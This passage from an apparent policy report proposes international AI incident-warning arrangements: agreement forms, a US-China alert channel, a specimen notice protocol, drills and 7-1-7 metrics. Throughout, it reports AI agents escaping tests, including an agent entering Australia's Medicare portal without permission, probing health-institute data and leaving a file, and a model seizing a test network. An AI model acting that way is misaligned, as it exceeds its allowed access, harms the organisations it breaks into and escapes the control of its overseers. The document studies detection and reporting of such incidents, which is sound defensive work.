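American intelligence officials have a serious argument for keeping the cryptographic work secret. VandeHei reports that some officials fear China could steal it, and that the laboratories are largely responsible for their own security. Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, so publishing the method could spread the problem from spy agencies to everybody.

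But the secret probably won't last long. One of Geo News' sources cites estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, secrecy gains about three months, while Britain's highest-priority systems have until the end of 2030 to move to post-quantum encryption. President Trump's June order gives the most important American systems until 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of encryption. The extra months help only if defenders know what to replace and use the time to replace it. Delay also does permanent damage because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read when they can.

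Many experts would go further and keep the research itself open. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry leaders and independent specialists think controls would harm national security. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans couldn't, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". They are probably right about the long run, but that doesn't mean a working attack on algorithms in use should be published immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI also defend open research, yet they chose not to publish theirs.

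Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof may need human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. Before Anthropic published its separate research on post-quantum encryption in late November, it showed the results to outside cryptographers as well as the government. The only known foreign check on the secret findings is the NCSC's statement that the discovery is valid, and Whitehouse did not say how his agency established that.

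Allies could also lose the help of their own experts. The NSA is considering US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies, which employ researchers from around the world. One of Geo News' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work. A citizen of an allied country could then discover a weakness in the encryption its hospitals use and be legally barred from warning its government.

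The public warning was also confusing. Caputo and colleagues report that mixed messages from officials and companies made it hard for even cybersecurity experts to judge how severe the threat was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. On 5 December the companies and the White House issued coordinated statements to calm the public, which they could have written in November while the matter was still secret.

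The restrictions on an annex should lapse on a fixed date unless the originator renews them and tells the allies why, because secrecy is easier to defend when it has an end date. If the annex describes a weakness in cryptography, that date should fall well before other countries are likely to find the weakness with their own models.

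## Choosing the members and the form of the agreement

Adding a government to a warning arrangement makes leaks more likely, but a government left out may be the next to find a foreign AI agent in its systems. The choice of members depends partly on the legal form, because some forms come with a membership list drawn up without AI in mind.

### Five forms compared

The times in this table are rough estimates based on earlier agreements.

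| Form | Time to set up | Legal force | Secrecy it can bear | Who it leaves out | If a government changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral memorandum | Weeks to months | Usually none | Whatever the two countries already trust each other with | Everyone else | It can stop at once |
| Small intelligence-based club | Months inside an existing club, years for a new one | Mostly custom | Very high | Most allies | It quietly shares less |
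| Extended network of evaluators | About a year | None | Low at present | Countries without an evaluator | It keeps attending but sends nothing |
| Hub inside the OECD, G7 or NATO | One to two years | Usually a political promise | Low at the OECD, high at NATO | Countries outside the host body | It can block decisions or stop sending |
| Treaty with its own secretariat | Two to ten years | Binding | Depends on the secretariat's security | Countries that don't ratify | It usually has to give notice, often a year |

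A memorandum is quick to conclude because it rarely needs a parliament's approval. Britain and the United States signed one on testing AI models in April 2024, five months after announcing their AI safety institutes. Governments can abandon one just as quickly. The two countries signed a broader technology memorandum, which also covered AI, in September 2025, and the United States had paused it by December, reportedly because of unrelated trade disputes. Ten countries would also need 45 memoranda to connect every pair. If the United States were one of the ten, its nine agreements would cover most notices, but the other countries would have no agreed way to compare what it had told them.

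An intelligence club could handle the secret annexes from the start. The Five Eyes began with a British-American agreement in 1946 and took ten years to reach five members, so a new club would probably grow slowly too. A member can also lose access to intelligence over an unrelated dispute. After New Zealand barred nuclear-armed ships from its ports in the 1980s, the United States cut back the intelligence it shared with it, although the club survived. For AI warnings, the most important country or bloc missing from the Five Eyes is the EU, which has the strongest reporting law.

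The network of government evaluators has the right experts and includes countries outside the usual alliances, such as Singapore and Kenya. It would need staffed focal points and a secure system before it could carry urgent warnings. Because members don't have to share anything, the others may not notice for months if one stops sharing.

Each existing body has a different shortcoming. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, already collects press reports of AI incidents and published a common reporting format in 2025, but it works mostly in the open and Singapore isn't a member. NATO has classified networks, but Australia, Japan and South Korea aren't members, and a NATO notice about a company's model would look like a military matter. The G7 has no permanent staff. It got around this in 2018 when it set up a system for sharing information on foreign threats to democracy, in which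 Canada runs the coordinating office and Australia and New Zealand take part as observers. An AI hub could work the same way. Wherever the hub sits, it needs standing permission to pass on notices, because the OECD and NATO normally decide by consensus and a single member could hold up a warning.

A treaty can bind governments and give a secretariat its own budget and powers, but it can take years to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, took about two years to negotiate, and it exempts national security. The nuclear warning convention took only five months, but the IAEA already existed and the Chernobyl reactor had just exploded. Governments can also leave a treaty, as the United States did when it withdrew from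 the WHO. A treaty that includes the United States looks unlikely for now, since President Trump spoke against global AI regulation at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

A small group of governments should probably start by signing a single memorandum together, with a hub hosted by one of them and evaluators who check the technical claims. A memorandum can't stop a regulator from using a report against the company that sent it, so each member should restrict such use in its own law, where the restrictions would also survive a change of government more easily. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Because the Act also applies to American developers that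 sell in Europe, the group would still receive some reports if the United States left. A departing member should give six months' notice and remain bound to protect the information it has received.

### What larger institutions would report

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sets out four institutions for governing the most advanced models. They are meant to do much more than provide warnings, but each would also change what governments learn.

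| Institution | What governments would learn | Gap in a warning system |
|---|---|---|
| National rules for the largest models | Planned training runs, security measures, large data centres and safety test results | No report when an agent breaks out |
| International AI Agency | Whether each country's rules meet a common standard | It would mainly check compliance, which is slower work than passing on warnings |
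| Secure Chips Agreement | Nothing directly, but countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips | Little hold over a country that controls the chips |
| US-led partnership of allies and companies | Findings from inside a shared project | Governments would be reporting on their own project |

The most useful item is the notice of a planned training run. The most capable models take months to train, so an ally would have time to find testers and secure equipment. Belfield points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so the notice can't replace a test result.

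The chip agreement is the weakest of the four for reporting. It would put pressure on chip-importing countries, most of which have few dangerous findings to report, and very little on the United States, which has most of them. Belfield thinks building these institutions may take years or decades. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) likewise proposes an expert commission to build agreement on AI's risks and an organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance. Both would help decide what counts as dangerous, but neither is designed to pass on a report overnight.

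A smaller IAEA-style check on national rules is still worth adopting. Before a country joins, a few experts from member countries could test whether its reporting law works and whether its offices can keep information secret.

### Is democracy the right entry test?

The main argument for admitting only democracies is that they are less likely to misuse the reports they receive. If officials misuse a company's report, the company can go to an independent court, journalists can expose the misuse and voters can punish the government. Many democracies also have agreements to protect one another's secrets. A government that sends a warning about a flaw has less reason to fear that another democracy will use the flaw in an attack.

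Democracies do spy on each other, however. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and sold rigged machines to more than 100 countries, including NATO allies. Democracies also compete for AI investment, so an industry ministry might welcome news that a foreign developer had failed a safety test.

A reporting duty can change quickly after an election. Belfield's proposal builds on early steps that included a US executive order requiring developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, four months after the proposal appeared.

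A club of democracies would also get no reports from Chinese developers, although people all over the world run their downloadable models. And borderline countries are hard to classify. Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, classes Singapore as partly free and Türkiye, a NATO member, as not free. Yet Singapore helped lead the evaluators' first joint exercise and would be a more useful member than many full democracies.

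Secure handling and a working domestic reporting law are better tests in one respect, because an inspector can check them. On their own, though, they would rule out the United States, which has the most to report but no clear federal reporting duty. China could come closer to passing because of its strict rule on reporting software flaws, even though its spies seem to receive some of the reports.

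The entry tests therefore also need to cover how members use the notices they receive. A member's law should restrict that use to defensive purposes, and a court, independent inspector or other body outside the executive should be able to act on a breach. Democracies are more likely to pass this test, but they wouldn't pass automatically. The American and British procedures for software flaws let agencies keep some flaws secret for use in attacks, so both countries would have to exclude from those procedures anything they learn through allied notices.

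The group would have to admit the United States before the country had a federal reporting law, because there would be much less to share without American notices. It could give the United States two years to pass the law, and in the meantime Washington could write reporting duties into its contracts with developers. Other applicants should get the same grace period. A country that can't yet protect secrets could still receive the restricted notices and join the exchange of annexes later.

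### What a country without frontier developers can offer

If members measured contributions by counting notices, Canada would always send the United States fewer than it received. The agreement would be fairer if each member had to contribute something it is able to provide.

*Evaluations* are the most obvious contribution. Both American and British agencies learn from AISI's tests what American models can do. A small country could specialise instead of copying AISI. Norway, for instance, could build tests of whether models can attack the control systems of power stations, and share them with the other members.

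*Incident data* come from wherever the harm occurs. Members could promise to keep access records from important government systems for a year and to answer technical questions about them within 24 hours. This would take little effort and give developers evidence they can't get from their own logs.

*Specialist staff* can fill gaps at a hub. Staffing one duty post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires at least five people after allowing for holidays. If offices in Ottawa, London and Canberra shared the post, staff could do nearly all the work during their own daytime. Staff from a small country also learn whom to call, which helps that country long after they return home.

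Market access gives the EU more influence over developers than its own AI industry would. A country with a small market can't bargain this way alone, because a developer could launch there later. If several small countries adopted the same rule, developers would find it harder to delay launching in all of them.

*Chip supply* looks like the strongest source of leverage, though it is more useful as an argument for admitting a country than as a way to punish members that fail to report. Belfield notes that many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. But nobody would believe a Dutch threat to stop exports over one late notice, and both governments rely on the United States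 for their defence. Membership would also be difficult for Taiwan, which most international bodies exclude. A technical hub could admit its cyber security office without recognising Taiwan as a state, much as the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC admits it as an economy.

### Washington's proposal to China

On 20 September 2026, just after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed AI issues. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing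 did not immediately say whether it accepted. Leaving out chips was sensible, since a dispute over exports could easily have blocked a modest agreement on warnings.

President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but late that evening the White House announced a very short one. The two countries had set up a regular dialogue and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Beijing confirmed the agreement the next day, using "AI" instead of the White House's "SI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

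Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for promptly reporting serious incidents involving their own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's public summary did not mention model testing. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

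Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global rules at the same summit, or with his statement in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). "Minimum guardrails" may refer to little more than the dialogue and channel the two governments had already announced.

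Other disputes could disrupt the channel. BigGo Finance also reported that Washington had tightened controls on AI chips just before the meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new curbs as a test of the improved relationship. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. The ministries say they want to allow normal exchanges, but a Chinese company might need permission to send technical details of an incident abroad.

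### A thin channel alongside a deep one

Rivals can agree to report dangerous incidents to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1971. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons. Neither had to explain how its weapons worked, and the United States continued to share far more with its NATO allies.

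The main purpose of such a channel is to keep an accident from looking like an attack. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that China and the United States have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a notice or how to respond to one. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese investigators would find an intruder using American IP addresses and, without a warning, might reasonably suspect the NSA.

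| | Notice to China | Notice to allies |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Time of entry, the system affected, the addresses the agent used and whether it has stopped | The same facts, plus the model version, the flaw it used and the safeguard that failed |
| What else the channel carries | Incidents that harm the other country or could look like an attack | Near misses and capability findings as well |
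| What the sender leaves out | Test methods and details of safeguards | Intelligence sources and company secrets that allies don't need |

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that outside experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on shared cybersecurity weaknesses and crisis management. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes.

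A government could abuse the channel by passing off its espionage as the work of an escaped AI agent. The notice should therefore contain details that the receiving government can check against its own records. Lying would then be riskier but still possible, so the receiving government should keep investigating. The receiving government may also refuse to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A written message to a technical office would still arrive during a political quarrel, even if nobody replied.

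Allies also need some protection from the arrangement. The United States should not pass an ally's information to China without that ally's consent, and it should send allies a copy of any notice it gives China about a danger they share. Otherwise, the United States could be committed to warning China promptly while Australia still depended on American goodwill for a warning.

### What members owe everyone else

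Most countries would have neither channel at first, but agents and attackers can reach their computers just as easily. Members should at least warn the affected organisation or its national cyber response team in any country, whatever they think of its government. They can find a contact in most cases, because more than 100 countries have joined the directory of cyber contact points that the United Nations opened in 2024. When members publish a warning, they should also send the public version to every country, in English and other languages.

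Members have selfish reasons to exchange information with non-member governments. An intruder can use a poorly defended computer in one country to attack another, and the first victim of a new kind of incident may be outside the group. Members also face political competition from China, which, according to Asia Times (2026), formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, in July 2026. If those governments hear nothing from the democracies, they have good reason to take their evidence to Beijing.

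Sharing warnings with non-members could weaken their incentive to join, but membership would still be worth the effort because only members would get the restricted notices, the secret annexes and the right to question a developer's home government. The hub should also accept reports from non-members and encourage them by offering technical help in return, as the offer of subsidised vaccine encouraged meningitis reports in Africa.

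The hardest case is when a government would probably use the details of a vulnerability to attack others or to punish whoever left the system exposed. Members could then warn the affected organization, such as a hospital or bank, directly, tell it how to close the vulnerability, and give its government the details only after a fix is widely available.

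## Writing the protocol, rehearsing it and measuring it

After signing an agreement, governments still need a procedure short enough for a duty officer to follow at night without calling a lawyer. The OECD's published common form for AI incident reports is the natural place to start, but the OECD designed it mainly for studying incidents afterwards, so it needs changes before anyone can use it for urgent warnings.

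### What the OECD form asks for

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 items of information that would let countries compare their reports. They began with 88 candidates from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, its portal for product recalls, and an independent incident database. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

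The form requires seven items: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. Anyone can submit a report, including users and victims. The lowest severity level is "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the form can cover near misses and, if that definition is read broadly, capability findings.

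The form makes the wrong fields mandatory for an urgent warning. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and its developer are optional, although a receiving government can hardly start work without them. Supporting material, severity and type of harm are mandatory, although the sender may not have them on the first day and a capability finding may have harmed nobody. One optional field is for the steps to reproduce the incident, which for a cryptographic weakness would mean writing down the attack. The form has no field for when the sender discovered the event, whether it is still going on, who else knows, or how widely the report may be shared, and it sets no time limits.

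These gaps come from how the OECD chose the fields. None of the four sources is an emergency warning system, so the items such a system needs were unlikely to appear in three of them. Perset and colleagues expect others to adapt the form and explicitly allow other reporting systems to make more fields mandatory. An alliance could therefore write a much shorter first notice and use all 29 items in the closing report, which would keep that report comparable with the OECD's data.

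### A specimen protocol

The protocol below is an illustration. No government has adopted it, and its time limits are guesses that exercises should test. It assumes that every member has a focal point staffed at all hours and that members have already agreed which events require a notice.

| Message | Who sends it | Time limit | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | The developer, to the focal points of its home country and the affected country | 24 hours after anyone at the company records the event | Eight short fields |
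| Acknowledgement | The duty officer at each focal point | One hour | The officer's name and who will hear next |
| Escalation | The affected country's focal point | The same day | The notice itself, sent to the affected organisation, the national cyber agency and the head of government's office |
| Fuller report | The developer | 72 hours after the first notice, then weekly until the event is over | The likely cause, what the system reached, and records the victim can compare with its own |
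| Closing report | The developer, with comments from its home government | 30 days after the event is over | The OECD's 29 items, the confirmed cause and what has changed |
| Correction | Whoever made the mistake | 24 hours after finding it | The wrong statement and the right one |

A developer reports a capability finding only to its home government, which then has 24 hours to send the allies a version without the dangerous details.

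The first notice has these fields:

| Field | In the OECD form |
|---|---|
| A person who can answer questions at any hour | Partly covered by the submitter's details, which are mandatory |
| What happened or what a test found, and the AI system's part in it | Mandatory |
| When it began, and when the sender first recorded it | The first date is optional, the second missing |
| Countries and organisations affected or at risk | Countries are optional, named organisations missing |
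| Developer, model and version | Optional |
| Whether it is still going on | Missing |
| What the receiver should check or do first | Missing |
| Who else knows, and how far the notice may travel | Missing |

The sender may answer "unknown" in any field except the first. The notice has no field for severity, because an early rating can be far too low, as at Fukushima, and lead an office to relax too soon. It does include a field for the AI system's part in the event. With a separate line stating that an AI agent had broken in on its own, OpenAI's email might have reached the right people in Canberra.

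In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have sent something like this on 13 August:

> One of our AI agents entered the Medicare statistics portal at Services Australia on 19 June without permission. We recorded this on 12 August. The agent ran on an unreleased internal model. It got in through the public reporting page without a password, read internal files and created a small test file. Earlier it had tried to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. We know of no activity since then, but we are still checking, and we can't yet say whether it obtained any passwords or keys. Please restrict the reporting page and look for the test file. We have told only the Australian and US focal points. You may share this with anyone who needs to act. Our duty officer will answer this number at any hour.

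The wording is invented, but the details of the break-in come from OpenAI's September email and the timeline in Information Age. OpenAI may not have known all of them by 13 August, but it could have written "unknown" for the rest and sent the notice anyway. The email it eventually sent had most of the right content. A single notice to a national focal point would also have covered the institute, which OpenAI did not tell until two weeks after it told Services Australia.

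The protocol should include a separate rule for corrections. Under it, OpenAI would have had to correct its email's statement about credentials and send the correction to everyone who received the notice. It would have faced no penalty for the error unless it had known the original statement was false. Without that protection, a company's lawyers have good reason to delay the first notice until every sentence is certain.

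Receiving governments also promise to use the information only for defence and to share it no more widely than the notice allows. They must warn the organisations at risk on the same day and tell the sender within 72 hours what they find in their own records. They must also honour the safe harbour by not punishing the reporter for reporting.

The Frontier Model Forum warned the NIST workshop in May 2026 against assuming that a reporting mandate can substitute for the ability to respond. This is a fair criticism of most reporting laws, which focus on the sender. The acknowledgement therefore has to name who will be told next, because an automatic receipt shows only that the message arrived.

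Somebody also has to use the closing reports. Wei and Heim, who examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treat what happens after a report as a separate part of the design, like who reports and whether they can stay anonymous. For AI, the hub could remove companies' names and send the lessons to all members and developers every three months.

### Replaying the Medicare case

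The Prime Minister's office heard about the Medicare breach 92 days after it happened. The table shows how long the news would have taken to reach the office under the protocol, under a rule requiring developers to review their agents' logs within seven days, and under both.

| | Days for OpenAI to notice | Days to tell Australia | Days to reach the Prime Minister's office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
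| What happened | 54 | 29 | 9 | 92 |
| Protocol only | 54 | 1 | 0 | 55 |
| Log review only | 7 | 29 | 9 | 45 |
| Both | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The protocol alone would have saved 37 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. Log review alone would have saved 47 days, but OpenAI and Services Australia would still have acted as slowly as they did. With both, the news would have reached the Prime Minister's office on Saturday 27 June, provided the focal point worked at weekends, which the agency's inbox does not.

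Earlier detection might also have prevented the next incident. If OpenAI had found the Medicare entry within a week, it would have had about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in to cut off live internet access in its research environments. It cut off that access only later.

The eight-day figure is a best case because it assumes the review would have recognised the break-in. Reviewers can miss one agent among a huge number of runs. If the review had an 80% chance of catching the break-in, and OpenAI otherwise found it after 54 days, as it did, the average total would be about 17 days. The same-day escalation is also optimistic, since it requires officials to pass on a claim before anyone has confirmed it.

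A disclosure deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to detect what must be disclosed. If a developer never looks at its records, a 24-hour deadline is no stricter than a 15-day one. Gomez and colleagues describe reporting rules as the top of three layers, with definitions below them and the data that somebody holds at the bottom. Gaps in the data weaken both layers above.

A simple detection duty would cover every agent run that can reach the open internet. Within seven days, the developer would have to check each run's records for contact with non-public systems and keep proof of the check. If it missed the check, the 24 hours for the first notice would start on the day the check was due. Under this rule, OpenAI's notice would have been due on 27 June, and its email of 10 September would have been 75 days late.

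Cost is a serious objection, because OpenAI's search through its old records cost more than US$500,000 a day. Checking one week of new runs should be much cheaper than searching a backlog of billions, but the company would have to pay for it every week. Limiting the duty to runs with internet access reduces the cost and gives developers a reason to run more tests offline.

Seven days is still slow for the most capable models. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's hardest test network in about 15 hours, so a weekly review would come too late to prevent the damage. Developers should use automatic alerts to catch dangerous activity as it happens, as OpenAI says its monitoring now does, and use the weekly review to check those alerts. Agencies should also monitor their own servers, since routine monitoring might have caught the new file that the Medicare agent left on one.

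### What nuclear exercises test

The IAEA rehearses the nuclear warning system through a series of Convention Exercises, or ConvEx. The IAEA (2025) describes three levels:

- *ConvEx-1* tests whether contact points can be reached at any hour and how quickly they respond.
- *ConvEx-2* practises one part of the system, such as filling in messages correctly, asking for help or forecasting how an accident will develop.
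- *ConvEx-3* simulates a severe emergency from start to finish, every three to five years.

The latest ConvEx-3 took place on 24 and 25 June 2025 and simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear plant. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part in the 36-hour exercise. The organisers added cyber security threats and a simulated social media storm. Bulgaria and Moldova practised matching their protective measures to Romania's, which addresses the kind of disagreement over evacuation distances that followed Fukushima. Teams from seven countries measured radiation on the ground and from the air.

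In *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025), the IAEA called the exercise a success and promised a final report on what to improve. The announcement gives no response times and lists no failures, so it is evidence that many countries took part but not that the warnings worked.

The most useful published result comes from a routine test of whether emergency contact points confirm a message. Only 42% did so in 2024, down from 51% in 2023, according to an IAEA review. Some offices may have read the message without confirming it, and many belong to countries with no nuclear plants. Even so, the rate is low for a system with a treaty almost 40 years old, a secure website and regular training. Participation in most of the smaller exercises was high, according to the same review, so perhaps offices do better when they know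 a message is coming.

Much of the system's use is for practice. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) reports that governments communicated 35 real events through its secure website in the year to June 2025, about one every ten days. Governments and the IAEA used the site's exercise version for more than 28 exercises in the same period. The focal points in an AI alliance may go weeks without a serious notice, so their staff will need practice to stay quick.

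### Rehearsing an AI warning

No allied governments appear to have announced a joint rehearsal of an AI warning in 2025 or 2026. The evaluators' network has run joint exercises, but those compared methods of testing models. The walkthroughs of past cases by Gomez and colleagues involved no duty officers and were not timed. The nearest precedent is from September 2024, when CISA brought together about 150 people from American agencies, companies and foreign governments to talk through a simulated cyber attack involving an AI system. CISA used the lessons in a guide to voluntary information sharing.

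An alliance could copy the IAEA's three levels at a faster pace.

Every month, the hub sends a test message at a random hour, and a person at each focal point has an hour to answer. Even if each of ten focal points answers 95% of the tests, all ten will answer only about 60% of them. Every country therefore needs a second contact in a different office.

Every three months, members practise one difficult step. In one drill, officials might have two hours to turn a ten-page secret finding into a version that a hospital can use. In another, a developer might report a break-in at five o'clock on a Friday.

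A full exercise takes place every year and includes developers, evaluators, an affected organisation and ministers' offices. A gap of three to five years is too long for AI, because today's models can do things that hardly anyone was planning for three years ago. The first notice should contain a mistake that participants have to correct. A journalist should call halfway through, and the home government should have a plausible reason to delay. Afterwards, the organisers send all members a record of the minute at which each office learned of the event.

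These exercises start when somebody sends a message, so they don't test detection. A government evaluator could test that separately by setting up a decoy server that looks like a foreign agency's private system. With the consent of a few senior people at the developer, the evaluator would have a test agent enter the server, then measure how long the company's ordinary staff took to notice and report the intrusion. There are few other ways to learn how many real break-ins a company is missing. Developers may object that a planted event wastes their investigators' time, but a few tests a year would take little of it.

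### Measuring with 7-1-7

Public health officials can measure how quickly they handle real outbreaks against a target called 7-1-7, which Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and colleagues proposed in 2021. A country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify the responsible authorities within 1 day of detecting it, and finish the first steps of its response within another 7 days. When a country misses a target, officials identify what caused the delay and who will fix it.

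In a 2023 study, Bochner and colleagues applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials detected just over half of the events in time, reported about seven in ten in time and completed the early response in time for about half. Only about a quarter of the events met all three parts of the target. A country can look fairly good at every stage and still be late at one or more stages in most events. The study only examined past events, so it can't show whether using the target makes countries faster.

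The same target works reasonably well for AI incidents.

| Stage | Target for an AI incident | Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days after the event begins | 54 days |
| Notice | 1 day after the developer records it | 29 days |
| First response | 7 days after the notice, the affected organisation has closed the weakness and checked its records, and others at risk have a warning | Repairs had begun after 4 days |

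Based on the Medicare figures, investigators would have looked first at OpenAI's monitoring and then at its disclosure process. The last row makes Services Australia look better than the rest of the story does, because the agency started repairs fairly quickly but took nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office. An alliance should therefore record when ministers and other agencies learn of an incident, as well as when technicians start work.

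A capability finding often involves no event to count from, so the alliance would count the days from the end of a test to the notice, and from the notice to an ally's first protective step.

### Signs of failure

The hub should also track the following signs and share the figures with every member.

| Sign | What to measure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Silence from a member with many developers | Months since its last notice, compared with its usual rate | A named official signs a monthly statement that there was nothing to report, and an evaluator checks a sample of developers' records |
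| Notices that follow press reports | Share of events that the hub first learned of from the press | The sender explains the delay within a week, and the members change the step that caused it |
| Floods of trivial notices | Share of urgent notices that led any receiver to act | Members move that type of event to the routine bulletin |
| Unread inboxes | Time until a person answers a test message | Unanswered messages go to a second office after an hour, then to a senior official by phone |
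| Allies learning of tests from publications | Days from the end of a test to the notice, and from the notice to publication | Evaluators get permission to share the main conclusion before they start testing |

Silence is the hardest of these to interpret, because a careful country and a secretive one can both go months without sending a notice. Suppose a member's developers average one reportable event a month. Even if the member reports every event, it would go three months without a notice about 5% of the time, so the hub should ask about the silence without accusing the member. Six months of silence would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. The monthly statement helps because an official who could otherwise blame an oversight for staying quiet would have to lie to hide an event.

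If the hub criticises every member whose notice arrives after a press report, members may start sending half-understood rumours to protect themselves. The press will sometimes be first for innocent reasons, such as when a victim speaks to a reporter before calling anyone else. The hub should worry about late notices when the developer or its government already knew, as Google did for nearly two months in the Gemini case.

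Governments and companies will also learn to game the measures. A developer can meet the 24-hour limit by answering "unknown" seven times in its notice, so the hub should count how many answers are still "unknown" after 72 hours. A ministry that wants a good detection score can claim that an event began later than it did, so it is worth comparing the ministry's dates with the victim's records. The hub should never rank members by how many incidents they report, because the easiest way for a member to improve its rank would be to stop reporting them.
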